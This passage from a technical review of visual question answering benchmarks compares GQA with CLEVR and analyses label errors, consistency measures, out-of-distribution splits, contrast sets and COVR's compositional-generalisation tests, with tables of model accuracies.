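The blind network's binary and open scores are both about five points below those of blind models on VQA 2.0. The two sets of questions differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that smoothing helped only moderately.

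The programs again allow a breakdown by question type, which shows that access to the image mattered much more for some questions than for others. On questions about the whole scene, such as the weather, MAC scored 60.82% and the blind network 27.22%. On questions that compare objects, such as "Who is taller, the boy or the girl?", MAC scored 60.04%, barely above the blind network's 57.79%.

On GQA's questions about whether an object exists, the blind network scored 74.33%, where always giving the most common answer would have scored about 50%. A blind network scored 61% on CLEVR's existence questions. GQA's decoys are believable but probably less typical of their scenes than real objects, so the wording of a question may hint at its answer.

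MAC's accuracy on GQA rose with the number of words in the question, perhaps because extra words contain extra hints. Accuracy was highest on questions with only one reasoning step. Most GQA questions need just two or three steps, so long chains of reasoning cannot explain why MAC did so much worse than people.

The language of the questions explains some of the gap between MAC and people. When Hudson and Manning gave MAC the programs that represent the questions instead of the worded questions, its accuracy rose from 53.8% to 59.7%, still about 30 points below human accuracy.

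Scores on GQA have risen slowly since then, whereas systems had almost solved CLEVR within two years. *Reasoning in Computer Vision* (2025), a survey, lists 60.3% for LXMERT, a Transformer from 2019, and 63.3% for LLaVA-1.5-13B, a vision-language model from 2023. In *Disagree to Prune* (2026), Li, Xie and colleagues measured 67.5% for InternVL3-38B, leaving out questions it answered with a stock phrase.

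Some of the remaining errors are in GQA's official answers. *CHIRP* (Roger, Humane and colleagues, 2025) examined 100 random GQA questions and found that the official answer was wrong for nine of them.

### Five other measures

Accuracy scores each question separately and counts a reasonable mistake the same as an absurd one. Hudson and Manning added five measures, which they could compute because they had a program for every question and a graph for every image.

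| Measure | Blind network | MAC | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 68.68% | 81.59% | 98.4% |
| Validity | 96.39% | 96.16% | 98.9% |
| Plausibility | 87.30% | 84.48% | 97.2% |
| Grounding | – | 82.24% | – |
| Distribution (lower is better) | 17.93 | 5.34 | – |

#### Consistency

Consistency measures whether a model contradicts itself. If the answer to "Is there a red apple to the left of the white plate?" is "yes", then the answer to "Is the plate to the right of the apple?" must also be "yes", and the answer to "What is the white thing to the right of the apple?" must be "plate". A computer can find these entailed questions with rules about programs, such as the rule that if X is above Y, then Y is below X. For each question the model answered correctly, the tester measures the model's accuracy on the entailed questions, then averages the results.

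MAC therefore contradicted its own correct answers about one time in five, while people almost never did. But the blind network scored 68.68%, so a model can seem fairly consistent without seeing the image. The four networks that received the question ranked in the same order on consistency as on accuracy, and each scored 28 or 29 points higher on consistency. So in 2019, consistency added little to what accuracy already showed about which network was better.

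Later researchers have used linked questions in a similar way. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) lists several such tests, beginning with GQA's, and objects that they show when related answers disagree but not which answer is wrong or why. *Seeking in Space* (2026), a benchmark of spatial reasoning, pairs questions that swap the viewer's position with the object the viewer faces, so the correct answers are mirror images. When commercial models had to explore the scene themselves, their answers broke this rule in 10 to 37% of cases. But no model's answers conflicted when they were all correct, and the paper concludes that inconsistency is a symptom of error, not a separate kind of failure. The same must be true in GQA, where a model that made no mistakes would be consistent. A contradiction still gives reason to suspect that an imperfect model's correct answer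 was lucky.

#### Validity and plausibility

Validity measures whether the answer is of the right type. "Purple" is a valid answer to "What color is the apple?", but "wooden" is not. Plausibility also requires the answer to make sense for the object. Under Stanford's definition, an answer to an open question is plausible if it occurs at least once with that object in the dataset's scene graphs. The scene graphs include red and green apples but no purple ones, so "purple" is valid but implausible.

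The blind network did slightly better than MAC on both measures. A model that always gives typical answers will rarely give an absurd one, even without access to the image. These scores are therefore evidence about a model's knowledge of the world, but almost none about its vision.

#### Grounding

Grounding, which applies only to models that use attention, adds up the attention weight on the image regions relevant to the question. For "What color is the umbrella the woman is holding?", a model that put 80% of its weight on the woman and the umbrella would score 80%, and one that mostly attended to the sky would score close to zero.

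MAC's grounding score of 82.24% suggests that it looked in the right places, but both MAC and bottom-up attention received the image already divided into objects. When Hudson and Manning gave them a plain grid instead, grounding fell to 43%. They took this as evidence that dividing the image into objects helps models to focus. It also means that grounding scores are comparable only between models that receive their images in the same form.

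#### Distribution

The distribution score compares how often a model gives each answer with how often it is the correct answer, within groups such as the colour of apples. It uses the chi-square statistic, which in its usual form adds up (predicted − true)² / true over all answers. Suppose the correct answers to 100 questions about apples are 50 red, 35 green and 15 yellow. A model that always answers "red" gets 50 + 35 + 15 = 100. One that answers "red" 55 times, "green" 33 times and "yellow" 12 times gets about 1.2.

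This measure detects models that give only the common answers, and MAC did much better on it than the blind network. But the score doesn't depend on which apple received which answer. In the example, a model could get every answer wrong and still match the distribution perfectly, by answering "red" for all the green and yellow apples and "green" or "yellow", in the right numbers, for all the red ones.

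### Training on one dataset, testing on the other

A program generates GQA's questions, so a model trained on them might learn a style of question that people don't use. To check this, Hudson and Manning trained MAC on GQA and tested it on VQA, which has questions written by people, and then did the reverse. The figures in brackets are after some extra training on the dataset used for the test.

| MAC trained on | Tested on VQA | Tested on GQA |
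|---|---|---|
| GQA | 52.1% (60.5%) | 54.06% |
| VQA | 68.3% | 39.8% (46.5%) |

Hudson and Manning regard MAC's score of 52.1% on VQA after training on GQA as evidence that GQA's questions are realistic and diverse, because a simple network trained on VQA scored 51.6%. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a model that saw only the questions had reached 50.4% on the first version of VQA, and MAC scored 16 points higher when trained on VQA.

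Part of that gap comes from the vocabulary. GQA's answers cover only 70.6% of VQA's, so a model trained on GQA has probably never learned some of the answers it needs for VQA. GQA also has no "why" questions and none that require reading text in the image or using outside knowledge.

In the other direction, MAC trained on VQA scored slightly lower on GQA than the blind network trained on GQA, which scored 41.07%. Few of VQA's questions are compositional, so MAC had little practice with chains of relations. Both datasets draw on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, so their images are similar and the test is mainly about the questions.

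### CLEVR and GQA compared

The table compares the two benchmarks. The figures for CLEVR come from Johnson and colleagues, except for MAC's score, which comes from *Compositional Attention Networks for Machine Reasoning*.

| | CLEVR | GQA |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the truth | The data from which a computer renders each image | Crowd workers' descriptions of photographs, which software and people then cleaned |
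| Completeness | Every object and relation | What workers mentioned, with detectors to check for missing objects |
| Images | 100,000 | 113,018 |
| Vocabulary | 3 shapes, 2 sizes, 2 materials, 8 colours | 1,740 kinds of object, 620 attributes, 330 relations |
| Possible answers | 28 | 1,878 |
| Question templates | 90 families with fixed programs | 524 patterns with nested descriptions |
| Balance | Random scenes and nearly even answers in each family | Smoothing at two levels, with the order of common answers kept |
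| Ambiguity | Geometry defines the spatial words, and the generator rejects any question without a single answer | Detectors, lists of similar concepts and other filters reduce it |
| Cost of the images and graphs | Less than five days on one graphics card | Over 33,000 workers and about 800,000 tasks, at $6–8 an hour, for Visual Genome alone |
| Blind network | 46.8% | 41.07% |
| MAC | 98.9% | 54.06% |
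| People | 92.6% | 89.3% |

People find CLEVR and GQA about equally hard, but MAC's accuracy is 45 points lower on GQA. The comparison cannot show why, because the benchmarks differ in almost every way, including their images, the number of things to recognise, the range of answers, the wording and the reliability of the official answers.

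## What control does GQA lose by using photographs?

A tester who uses photographs cannot choose what each picture contains and depends on people to record it. Some of GQA's official answers are wrong because programs compute them from scene graphs that contain people's mistakes. The photographs also show common things far more often than uncommon ones, so a model can still do well by guessing what is usual.

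### Wrong and missing answers

Each mistake in a GQA scene graph carries over into every question that depends on it. Roger and colleagues (2025) found nine wrong answers among 100 GQA questions and calculated that the true share could be anywhere from 3.4% to 14.6%. In *'Just because you are right, doesn't mean I am wrong'*, Luo, Sampat and colleagues (2021) checked 600 questions from one of GQA's test sets by hand, found a similar share of wrong answers and identified six kinds of problem.

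| Problem | Example | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| The official answer is wrong | "Do the door and the logo have the same color?" The official answer is "yes", but the door is white and the logo green. | 6.7% |
| The object is not clearly visible | "Does the marker look narrow?" The picture shows no marker. | 4.3% |
| The question fits several objects | A question about "the person in front of the cabinets", where two people stand | 5.8% |
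| Several answers are right | "Which place is it?" GQA accepts "road" but not "street". | 7.0% |
| A synonym or broader word is also right | "Who is holding the bat?" GQA accepts "batter" but not "batsman". | 9.1% |
| Singular or plural | "Who is wearing the dress?" The official answer is "women", but there is only one. | 1.0% |

If no question has more than one of these problems, they affect a third of the sample, but only 6.7% of the official answers are plainly false. Many of the other problems arise because GQA accepts only one answer, which it takes from the graph, whereas VQA collected answers from ten people for each question.

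To measure how much this strictness lowers scores, Luo and colleagues gathered words similar to each official answer and used a language model to discard those that did not fit in its place. When they gave credit for up to six answers per question, LXMERT's accuracy on GQA rose from 60.06% to 64.55%. On VQA 2.0 it rose by less than one percentage point.

The scene graphs omit some kinds of detail more often than others. The survey *Visual Question Answering* (2016) looked for the answers to Visual Genome's questions in the scene graphs of the same images. When the answer to a "what" question was missing, it was usually a colour or a material, probably because the annotators thought such details too fine to record. *Point and Ask* (2020), which also built questions from Visual Genome, reports that people disagreed with the official answer in 12.3% of cases because they had given another reasonable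 one (one coat could be called gray or brown), and in only 1.0% because the annotation was wrong. Visual Genome's labels therefore seem to be incomplete much more often than false.

Wrong labels can also favour one answer. The POPE benchmark tests whether models can tell if an object is in a photograph, and it takes its answers from the annotations of COCO, one of the sources of GQA's pictures. *RePOPE* (2025) re-annotated POPE's 500 images. Among questions labelled "yes", 9.3% of the labels were wrong and another 13.8% were unclear, often because the picture showed a similar object, such as a teddy bear instead of a bear. Among questions labelled "no", 1.7% were wrong and 4.3% unclear. These errors would lower the score of an accurate model more than that of a model biased towards "yes".

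### Common answers and rare ones

More careful annotation could correct the labels, but it would not change what people photograph. Kervadec and colleagues used the bias that remained in GQA after smoothing to build GQA-OOD (short for "out of distribution"). They kept GQA's training questions and sorted its validation and test questions as follows:

1. They started from GQA's local groups, such as all questions about the colour of roses.
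2. They divided each group's entropy by the highest value possible for its number of answers, which gives 1 for a perfectly even group. They kept only groups below 0.9.
3. In each remaining group, they worked out the average number of questions per answer. An answer counts as rare if it has at most 1.2 times that number, and as frequent if it has more.

In an invented group of 100 questions about roses, 50 have the answer "red", 28 "pink", 15 "white" and 7 "yellow". Its entropy is 85% of the maximum, so the group is kept. The limit for a rare answer is 1.2 times the average of 25 questions per answer, or 30, so only "red" is frequent. "Pink" counts as rare, although it is the answer to more than a quarter of the questions. With a factor of 0.3 instead of 1.2, the limit would be 7.5 and only "yellow" would be rare.

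The validation split of GQA-OOD has 51,045 questions. The test split has 2,796, of which 1,733 have frequent answers and 1,063 have rare ones. The table gives accuracy on the test split.

| System | All | Frequent answers | Rare answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 21.6% | 24.1% | 17.8% |
| Blind network | 30.7% | 34.8% | 24.0% |
| Bottom-up attention | 46.4% | 49.1% | 42.1% |
| LXMERT | 54.6% | 57.7% | 49.8% |

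LXMERT loses only eight points on the rare answers, but "rare" here includes cases like the pink roses. When Kervadec and colleagues narrowed the definition on the validation questions, the models' accuracy fell to about 30 points below their overall score. LXMERT gave a frequent answer to 25% of the questions whose correct answer was rare when the factor was 1.2, and to 42% when it was 0.3.

Overall accuracy can hide this dependence almost completely. Kervadec and colleagues trained the bottom-up attention model once on GQA's smoothed questions and once on the unsmoothed ones. Smoothing raised overall accuracy only from 59.8% to 60.7%, but it raised accuracy on rare answers, under the strictest definition of rare, from 18.3% to 24.6%.

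A model that received the objects from GQA's annotations instead of the image, to simulate perfect sight, did nearly as well on rare answers as on frequent ones. Kervadec and colleagues take this as evidence that a model that sees well can learn to reason without relying on common answers. The result may somewhat overstate the model's ability, because its input came from the same annotations as the official answers. If an annotator labelled a tree "bush", the model received "bush", and "bush" was the correct answer.

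#### Methods for removing bias

Researchers had already designed training methods to stop models from relying on common answers. One, RUBi, adds a branch to the network that receives only the question. During training, the branch learns the patterns in the wording, so the rest of the network learns them less. The researchers remove the branch before the test. Two related methods, BP and LM, calculate how common each answer is in the training data and use that in the same way. Kervadec and colleagues applied all three to bottom-up attention.

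| Method | VQA-CP | GQA-OOD, frequent answers | GQA-OOD, rare answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% | 49.1% | 42.1% |
| RUBi | 44.2% | 40.8% | 35.7% |
| LM | 52.0% | 35.9% | 32.2% |
| BP | 39.9% | 34.5% | 30.8% |

None of the methods raised accuracy on the rare answers, and all of them lowered it on the frequent ones. They stopped the network from learning which answers are common but did not teach it to recognise the rare ones. LM's lead over the other two on VQA-CP was misleading. Some methods exploit knowledge of how VQA-CP's makers changed the mix of answers between training and testing. VQA-CP also has no validation set, so developers often tuned their methods on the test questions.

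### Changing one word of the question

In CLEVR, Mouselinos and colleagues could move the objects and ask the same question again. A tester can't move the objects in a photograph but can change the question. In *Automatic Generation of Contrast Sets from Scene Graphs*, Bitton, Stanovsky and colleagues (2021) did this for about 29,000 of GQA's validation questions. A contrast set consists of a test question and slightly altered versions of it that have different answers.

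One photograph shows a zebra, a puddle and a fence. The answer to "Is there a fence near the puddle?" is "yes". The program replaces "fence" with another object, such as "wall", and checks the scene graph. The graph has no wall, so the new answer is "no". The program makes up to five such changes per question, each to a single object or relation.

Bitton and colleagues altered the questions in six ways and tested MAC and LXMERT, the two best systems on GQA whose code was public. Each cell gives accuracy on the original questions, then on the altered ones.

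| Original question | Altered part | MAC | LXMERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| What color is the cat? | Object | 49% → 49% | 69% → 62% |
| On which side is the dishwasher? | Object | 68% → 57% | 94% → 81% |
| Are there any cats near the boat? | Object | 85% → 66% | 98% → 79% |
| Do you see laptops or cameras? | Object | 88% → 53% | 95% → 65% |
| Is the boy to the right of the man? | Object | 85% → 44% | 96% → 69% |
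| Is the boy to the right of the man? | Relation | 71% → 38% | 93% → 55% |
| All | | 64.9% → 51.5% | 83.9% → 67.2% |

The largest losses came on questions about left and right. A model that ignores the relation gives the same answer to "right of the man" and "left of the man", so whenever it gets the original question right, it gets the altered one wrong. This would explain why MAC scored 38% on questions with two possible answers.

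Gaps in the graphs can make the answers to the altered questions wrong, as would happen if the photograph did have a wall that nobody had recorded. Bitton and colleagues therefore had crowd workers answer 553 pairs of original and altered questions. The workers got 76.6% of the originals and 72.3% of the altered questions right, and mismatches between picture and graph accounted for nearly all of the difference. The models lost 13 and 17 points, three to four times as much, so faulty graphs explain only a small part of their losses.

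LXMERT also scored higher than the workers on the original questions, 83.9% against 76.6%. The comparison is rough because the workers answered only a sample, but a model that beats people on questions with faulty answers has probably learned some of the annotators' habits as well as how to interpret images.

A model can answer a question correctly but fail on slightly altered versions of it. When each question had one altered version, LXMERT answered both correctly 63.4% of the time. When each had up to five, it answered the whole set correctly 46.1% of the time, although its accuracy on the individual altered questions hardly changed.

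Training on altered questions helped, as extra training had on CoGenT and CLOSURE. After Bitton and colleagues added 80,000 of them to the training data, MAC's accuracy on the contrast sets rose to 68.4% and LXMERT's to 77.2%, with little or no loss on the original questions.

Newer models still have a similar weakness. *Describe, Don't Decide* (Wu and Latecki, 2026) asked eight openly available models whether two things in a GQA photograph had the same colour, and then whether they had different colours. The answers should be opposites, but the models contradicted themselves on 31.4% of the questions.

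### Is it wrong to guess?

Hudson and Manning's defence of educated guesses is convincing when a picture is unclear. A person who glimpses a rose in a dark photograph and says "red" has used experience well. Some researchers have tried to build this kind of guessing into their models. A method described in a survey by Faria, Bastos and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Question Answering*, trains one part of the network to judge the individual picture without help from common answers, and another to estimate which answers are likely from the type of question. Combining the two narrowed the gap between a model's scores on VQA 2.0 and VQA-CP.

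Guessing is harder to defend when the picture is clear. *Vision Language Models are Biased* reports that leading models averaged 17.05% accuracy on counting questions about altered versions of familiar things, such as a logo like Adidas's with four stripes instead of three. These pictures were clear enough that the models did not have to guess.

Testers can also give rare cases more weight instead of looking for more of them, and this can change how models rank. In Wu and Latecki's test, three quarters of the 670 questions were about pairs that differed in colour or material, so a model that always answered "different" would score about 75%. Qwen3.5 had the highest accuracy of the eight models, 79.1%, but it was right on 97.0% of the differing pairs and only 25.6% of the matching ones. InternVL3.5 was right on 51.8% of the differing pairs and 76.2% of the matching ones, or about 58% overall.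 If the two kinds of pair counted equally, Qwen3.5 would score 61.3% and InternVL3.5 64.0%.

Weighting rare cases more heavily magnifies any errors in their labels. In the invented group of roses, giving every colour equal weight makes each yellow rose count about seven times as much as a red one. If two of the seven roses labelled yellow are really red, only 2% of the labels in the group are wrong, but 29% of the yellow labels are, and the roses labelled yellow now make up a quarter of the score. GQA-OOD reuses GQA's answers, so wrong answers may be more common in its rare part. Weights also cannot help when the collection has no photograph of the rare case.

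### What a GQA score means in 2026

GQA scores have barely changed while models have improved greatly elsewhere. In November 2026, Li and colleagues measured several openly available models on GQA, VQA 2.0 and POPE.

| Model | GQA | VQA 2.0 | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.5% | 80.7% | 90.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 62.5% | 82.4% | 91.1% |
| InternVL3-14B | 63.6% | 79.8% | – |
| InternVL3-78B | 65.7% | 83.6% | – |
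| Gemma 4 31B | 47.3% | 64.5% | 91.0% |

LXMERT had scored 60.3% in 2019, after training on GQA's own questions. Gemma 4's low score probably reflects how it words its answers more than how well it sees the images. It matches the Qwen models on POPE, where the answer is "yes" or "no", but falls far behind them on both benchmarks that ask for a short answer in the model's own words. GQA's scoring program compares that answer with the official one letter by letter, so "street" is marked wrong if the official answer is "road".

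Results from other short-answer benchmarks suggest how often scorers reject acceptable answers. *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (2026) used a language model to review answers that the official scorers had rejected. The language model accepted 21–32% of them on TextVQA and 28–48% on ST-VQA, two benchmarks about text in photographs. If the TextVQA share held for GQA, a model with a score of 65% would have answered 72–76% of the questions acceptably. Wrong labels would account for several more points.

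Faulty answers and strict scoring cannot explain the whole shortfall. The crowd workers whom Hudson and Manning tested were scored against the same official answers and reached 89.3%, more than 20 points above the best model in the table. However, human accuracy on GQA is uncertain, since Bitton and colleagues measured 76.6% on their selection of questions.

Small differences between models' GQA scores are harder to trust. Roger and colleagues conclude that two models within three points of each other on GQA may be equally good, because at least 3.4% of the dataset's answers are probably wrong. This is a little too strong, since a wrong answer in the dataset usually lowers both models' scores. The faulty questions could create a three-point gap only if one model matched most of the wrong answers and the other matched almost none. That is unlikely for two similar models, but more plausible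 when one has trained on GQA and learned its annotators' habits.

Label errors will matter more as models improve, because faulty questions will make up a growing share of those that remain unsolved. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this on ImageNet, a collection of photographs with one label each. When its 50,000 validation images were relabelled, 11.1% of the original labels proved wrong. Among the images where all 66 of Guo's classifiers disagreed with the original label, 61% were mislabelled. Benchmarks derived from a flawed collection can also contain label errors. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) reports that error rates in sets built from ImageNet are 1.7 to 5.8 times as high as in ImageNet itself.

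The effect on GQA is unlikely to be the same, since its answers come from graphs and programs. But when every model fails a GQA question, the question may be hard or faulty, and someone has to look at the photograph to find out which, whereas a program can check this in CLEVR.

### Letting people write the questions

Some benchmark makers avoid faulty graphs by not using graphs. In *SPATIALAB* (Wasi, Faisal and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators wrote questions directly about real images, which the researchers had found on the web or photographed themselves. Other annotators then checked each question and its answer for ambiguity, and a final round of annotation settled the official answers. The benchmark has 1,400 questions about spatial reasoning, in 30 types.

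Because the questions don't come from a generator, they can go well beyond the two or three steps typical of GQA. Some ask whether a stack of objects would stay up, and about one in six requires the reader to rotate an object mentally. The pictures are far more crowded than CLEVR's, with 21 objects on average, more than half of them partly hidden.

The best model on the multiple-choice version, InternVL3.5-72B, scored 54.93%, and people scored 87.57%. Random guessing would score 25%. When models had to write the answer themselves, the best model, GPT-5-mini, scored 40.93%, and people scored 64.93%. The strongest models in the comparison date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

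Human accuracy fell by nearly 23 points, to 64.93%, when the answer options were removed, which suggests that careful human review had not eliminated questions with several reasonable answers. The human score also makes models' open-ended scores hard to interpret, because an answer marked wrong may be one that many people would give.

SpatiaLab also lacks the programs and graphs that GQA's testers could use, so a computer cannot derive a linked question to check for contradictions, swap "left" for "right" and work out the new answer, or sort the questions by their number of steps. People would have to do each of these by hand. The effort of writing questions also keeps the benchmark small. A type may have as few as 25 questions, so one lucky guess can raise its score by four percentage points. GQA could generate eight times as many questions about a single photograph.

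## Can new combinations be tested on real images?

Making a compositional split requires knowing which combinations each question contains. This was possible for CLOSURE because every CLEVR question has a program, but questions that people write about photographs usually have none. *C-VQA* (Agrawal, Kembhavi and colleagues, 2017) nevertheless rearranged VQA 1.0 so that the test questions and answers combined familiar concepts in new ways. Existing models did much worse on this split, but it was based on the words of the questions and answers, so it could not show which reasoning steps were new to a model.

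GQA has photographs and a program for every question, but it is poorly suited to repeating CLOSURE's experiment, for reasons Bogin, Gupta and colleagues (2021) give in *COVR*. When they replaced every name in GQA's programs with the same placeholder, so that "Is the tray on the table black or brown?" and "Is the cat on the sofa gray or white?" counted as one program, only 79 distinct programs remained. In a fair split, every operation in the test set must also appear in training, so that only the combinations are new. With 79 programs, there are few ways to make such a split. GQA also lacks words such as "all" and "none", and it has no counting questions.

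Many GQA questions also lack good distractors. If a photograph shows only one man, a model can answer a question about "the man who is catching a frisbee and wearing jeans" by finding the man and ignoring the frisbee and jeans. The question's program may be a new combination, but the model doesn't have to carry out all of it. CLEVR's generator can add distractors to a scene, but the contents of a photograph are fixed.

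### How COVR finds its distractors

COVR asks each question about a set of up to five photographs, so that other pictures can supply the distractors that one picture lacks. It takes its scene graphs from GQA and from imSitu, a collection of photographs each labelled with an action and its participants, such as a person measuring a wall with a tape.

The generator starts with a small piece of one scene graph, called a subgraph, such as a man catching a frisbee and wearing jeans. Each object in a subgraph can have up to one attribute and two relations, and a chain can be up to two relations long. The generator then searches all the other graphs for photographs that contain the same subgraph, so that questions about counts or "all" have several matching photographs to cover. It also looks for photographs with a subgraph that differs in one or two parts, such as a woman catching a frisbee and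 wearing jeans, or a man holding a frisbee and wearing shorts.

When Bogin and colleagues trained a model with random photographs in place of these near misses, its accuracy on the test fell from 67.6% to 56.9%.

Human annotation causes two problems for this search. The first is that annotators can describe the same thing in different words. A woman using a phone is a bad distractor for a woman holding a phone, because she is probably doing both. Bogin and colleagues labelled more than 6,000 pairs of words by hand and trained a language model on them to predict whether two terms exclude each other. On held-out pairs, the model was right about 95% of the time for objects and attributes and 82.5% of the time for relations. For relations, the label can depend on the order of the pair. A man standing near a motorcycle is a fair distractor for "riding a motorcycle", but a man riding one is not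 a fair distractor for "near a motorcycle".

Missing annotations are the other problem, as they were for GQA. The researchers trained LXMERT to predict whether a simple description fits a picture, and discarded a distractor if every part of the original description seemed to fit it. They also looked for objects the annotators had skipped. If a graph listed three apples, for example, the program blanked out those three and used LXMERT to check whether the picture still contained an apple.

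Once it has a subgraph and its related photographs, the generator fills in one of 15 templates, each with conditions on the pictures. For example, "Is the sink that is below a towel white?" requires another sink of a different colour that also differs in some other way, such as being below a mirror. If only the colour differed, "the sink that is below a towel" would describe both sinks. Questions from other templates compare two counts, check whether something holds for all members of a group, or count the photographs that contain exactly two of something. The 15 templates together produce 640 distinct programs with the names removed, eight times as many as GQA.

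The generator produced about 14 million questions, and the researchers kept a balanced set of 262,000. Three quarters of the training questions appear with at least two different answers, each paired with its own set of photographs. VQA 2.0 had used the same method to discourage guessing.

Crowd workers then checked every question meant for testing and rejected 17%. In a sample of 40 rejected questions, 53% had failed because of missing annotations and another 17% because of wrong ones, so GQA's annotation problems had got past the automatic filters. The researchers did not check the training questions this way, and faults are presumably about as common in them as in the unchecked test questions. Workers also reworded the test questions into fluent English, changing "There are less boats that are on water than surfboards that are on water" to "There are fewer boats on water than surfboards."

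### Withholding a combination

Each program lets a computer check whether its question has certain features, such as containing the word "all", involving counting, or coming from a particular template. Bogin and colleagues call these features "properties" and use them to build their splits.

In a zero-shot split, the model has no training examples of the tested combination. For example, training can include "All birds are black", where "all" applies to a plain noun, and "No man that is next to a horse is standing", where "no" applies to a longer description. The researchers remove every training question that applies "all" to a longer description, then test the model on questions of that kind, such as "All computer mice that are on a mouse pad are black." Other zero-shot splits withhold a whole template or a random fifth of the programs, or keep 65 randomly chosen pairs of names from appearing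 together in any training question. In a few-shot split, the model sees 250 training examples of the tested property instead of the usual thousands.

Raw accuracy on such a split is hard to interpret, because models make many mistakes on photographs even when nothing is new. The generalisation score allows for this by comparing three versions of a model on the same test questions. One sees only the text, which shows how far guessing goes. One trains without the tested combination. The last trains on a random sample of all the questions, equally large but with the combination included:

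generalisation score = (without combination − text only) / (with combination − text only)

For "all" with a longer description, the text-only model scored 50.8%, the model that had never seen the combination scored 57.7%, and the one that had seen it scored 77.3%. The score is

(57.7 − 50.8) / (77.3 − 50.8) = 6.9 / 26.5 ≈ 26%.

So the model gained about a quarter of what it could have gained from the images if the combination had been in its training data. A score of 100% would mean that leaving the combination out of training made no difference.

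### What the models could and could not combine

The main results are for VisualBERT, a vision-language model from 2019 that is small by current standards. It processes the question with each photograph separately, and an added network combines the results. The table gives its accuracies on some of the zero-shot splits and generalisation scores calculated from them.

| Withheld from training | Text only | Without combination | With combination | Score |
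|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 pairs of names | 47.5% | 69.3% | 71.0% | 93% |
| Counting objects that have a stated attribute | 41.2% | 58.7% | 62.6% | 82% |
| A random fifth of the programs | 43.8% | 49.5% | 61.5% | 32% |
| "All" with a longer description | 50.8% | 57.7% | 77.3% | 26% |
| Yes/no questions that involve a count | 49.8% | 41.7% | 77.6% | below 0% |
| Questions that offer a choice of two objects | 52.0% | 1.6% | 62.6% | below 0% |
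| Yes/no questions about an attribute | 49.6% | 0.0% | 75.4% | below 0% |

VisualBERT handled new pairs of words almost perfectly but did badly on new arrangements of reasoning steps. It scored 70% or lower in 10 of the 21 setups. Bogin and colleagues suggest that models are worse at combining large structures than small ones, but they do not determine exactly where the boundary lies.

Always answering "yes" would have earned about 50%, so a model that scored 0% cannot have been giving yes/no answers at all. Its training included questions such as "Is the table that is under donuts dark or tan?", where the answer is an attribute. It may well have treated "Is the towel that is on a floor pink?" as the same kind of question and replied with a colour. The score shows that the model did not recognise what kind of answer the question called for, but it is weak evidence about whether the model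 could see a pink towel.

In the few-shot splits, a new operation was easier to learn when the training data included many examples of related ones. With 250 examples covering "all", "some" and "none" together, the score was 18%. With 250 examples of "all" and many more of the other two, it was 76%. Fifty examples hardly helped, and most of the improvement came between 125 and 2,500 examples.

ViLBERT, which has the same size and pretraining data as VisualBERT, also scored 0% on the yes/no questions about attributes. But its generalisation score for "all" with a longer description works out at 54%, twice VisualBERT's. A single generalisation score is therefore a rough measure, especially since the researchers do not report how much scores varied between training runs for that split.

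VisualBERT generally did worse when workers reworded the questions in ordinary language. When the questions contained no withheld combinations, it scored 67.6% on the generated wording and 57.9% on the workers' rewording. People scored 91.9% on a sample of 160 reworded questions. Most generalisation scores also fell. For example, with 250 examples of "all", the score dropped from 76% to 43%.

### Which of CLOSURE's findings recur

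Like CLOSURE, COVR separates the effect of new questions from that of the pictures. It does so by testing models with different training on the same questions and photographs. The main result of both is that models trained on every part of a question can fail when the parts are arranged in an unfamiliar way, as FiLM did when CLOSURE put a "same as" phrase after "or".

VisualBERT lost less than two points on new pairs of names in COVR, so CoGenT's finding does not recur. But COVR's test is milder. It withholds only 65 of thousands of possible pairs, and each name still appears at least 50 times in training, while CoGenT removes half of the colours from every cube and cylinder. VisualBERT was also pretrained on captioned photographs, which may have included some of the "new" pairs.

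*Generalization Differences between End-to-End and Neuro-Symbolic Vision-Language Reasoning Systems* (Zhu, Thomason and Jia, 2022) allows a closer comparison with CLOSURE by testing a system like NS-VQA on COVR's splits. The system's translator is the language model T5.

With COVR's original programs, this system scored 0% on every withheld template because the program language had a separate operation for each kind of choice. Choosing between two objects, for instance, was a single operation called "choose_name", and a translator cannot produce an operation that was missing from its training data. Zhu and colleagues split these operations into reusable parts, such as "choose" and "name", which reduced their number from 33 to 17.

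| Withheld from training | VisualBERT | T5, original programs | T5, rewritten programs | Rewritten, with true scene graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that offer a choice of two objects | 1.6% | 0.0% | 46.2% | 50.9% |
| Yes/no questions about an attribute | 0.0% | 0.0% | 24.9% | 34.4% |
| Whether all members of a group share an attribute | 71.2% | 0.0% | 44.8% | 48.4% |
| Counting objects that have a stated attribute | 58.7% | 68.1% | 70.9% | 99.1% |

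On the three withheld templates, using the true scene graphs added only 4 to 10 points, so most of the errors came from translation, as they did for NS-VQA on CLOSURE's hardest tests. On the counting questions, the translator was almost perfect, but the system still lost 28 points because it misread the photographs. NS-VQA had hardly any such losses on CLEVR's simple scenes, but on photographs, the final answers alone would not have separated translation errors from errors in reading the image.

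VisualBERT's 71.2% in the third row shows that a combination can be new in one respect and familiar in another. The question "Do all cats that are on a floor have the same color?" has a program unlike any in training, but its wording resembles that of training questions about whether two particular animals have the same colour. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this similarity helped the end-to-end models, while the translator had to produce an unfamiliar program.

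Zhu and colleagues changed phrases such as "at least" in COVR's questions to "less than", which reverses the answer. VisualBERT's accuracy on one template fell from 87.6% to 21.1%, because it mostly gave the same answers as before. After the researchers added up to five examples of the new wording to the training data, the translating system improved quickly, as such systems had on CLOSURE, while VisualBERT improved much more slowly.

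COVR's sets of photographs allowed a shortcut that was impossible in CLOSURE. Zhu and colleagues took questions such as whether at least one image shows exactly two women carrying surfboards. They paired each original photograph with unrelated ones, asked the question about each new set, and counted the overall answer as "yes" if any reply was "yes". This cannot change the correct answer, and the translating system's accuracy stayed at about 71%. VisualBERT's accuracy fell from 72.1% to 52.5%, and 93% of its replies were "no". It had apparently learned to treat a set full of irrelevant pictures as a sign that the answer was "no".

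### Splits since COVR

The name COVR is now also used for data without images. *Unobserved Local Structures Make Compositional Generalization Hard* (2022) uses only questions and programs from a similar generator, and *Reinforcing Compositional Retrieval* (2025) uses ten splits of this kind. Scores on this data measure how well a language model writes programs, so they are not evidence of how well models handle photographs.

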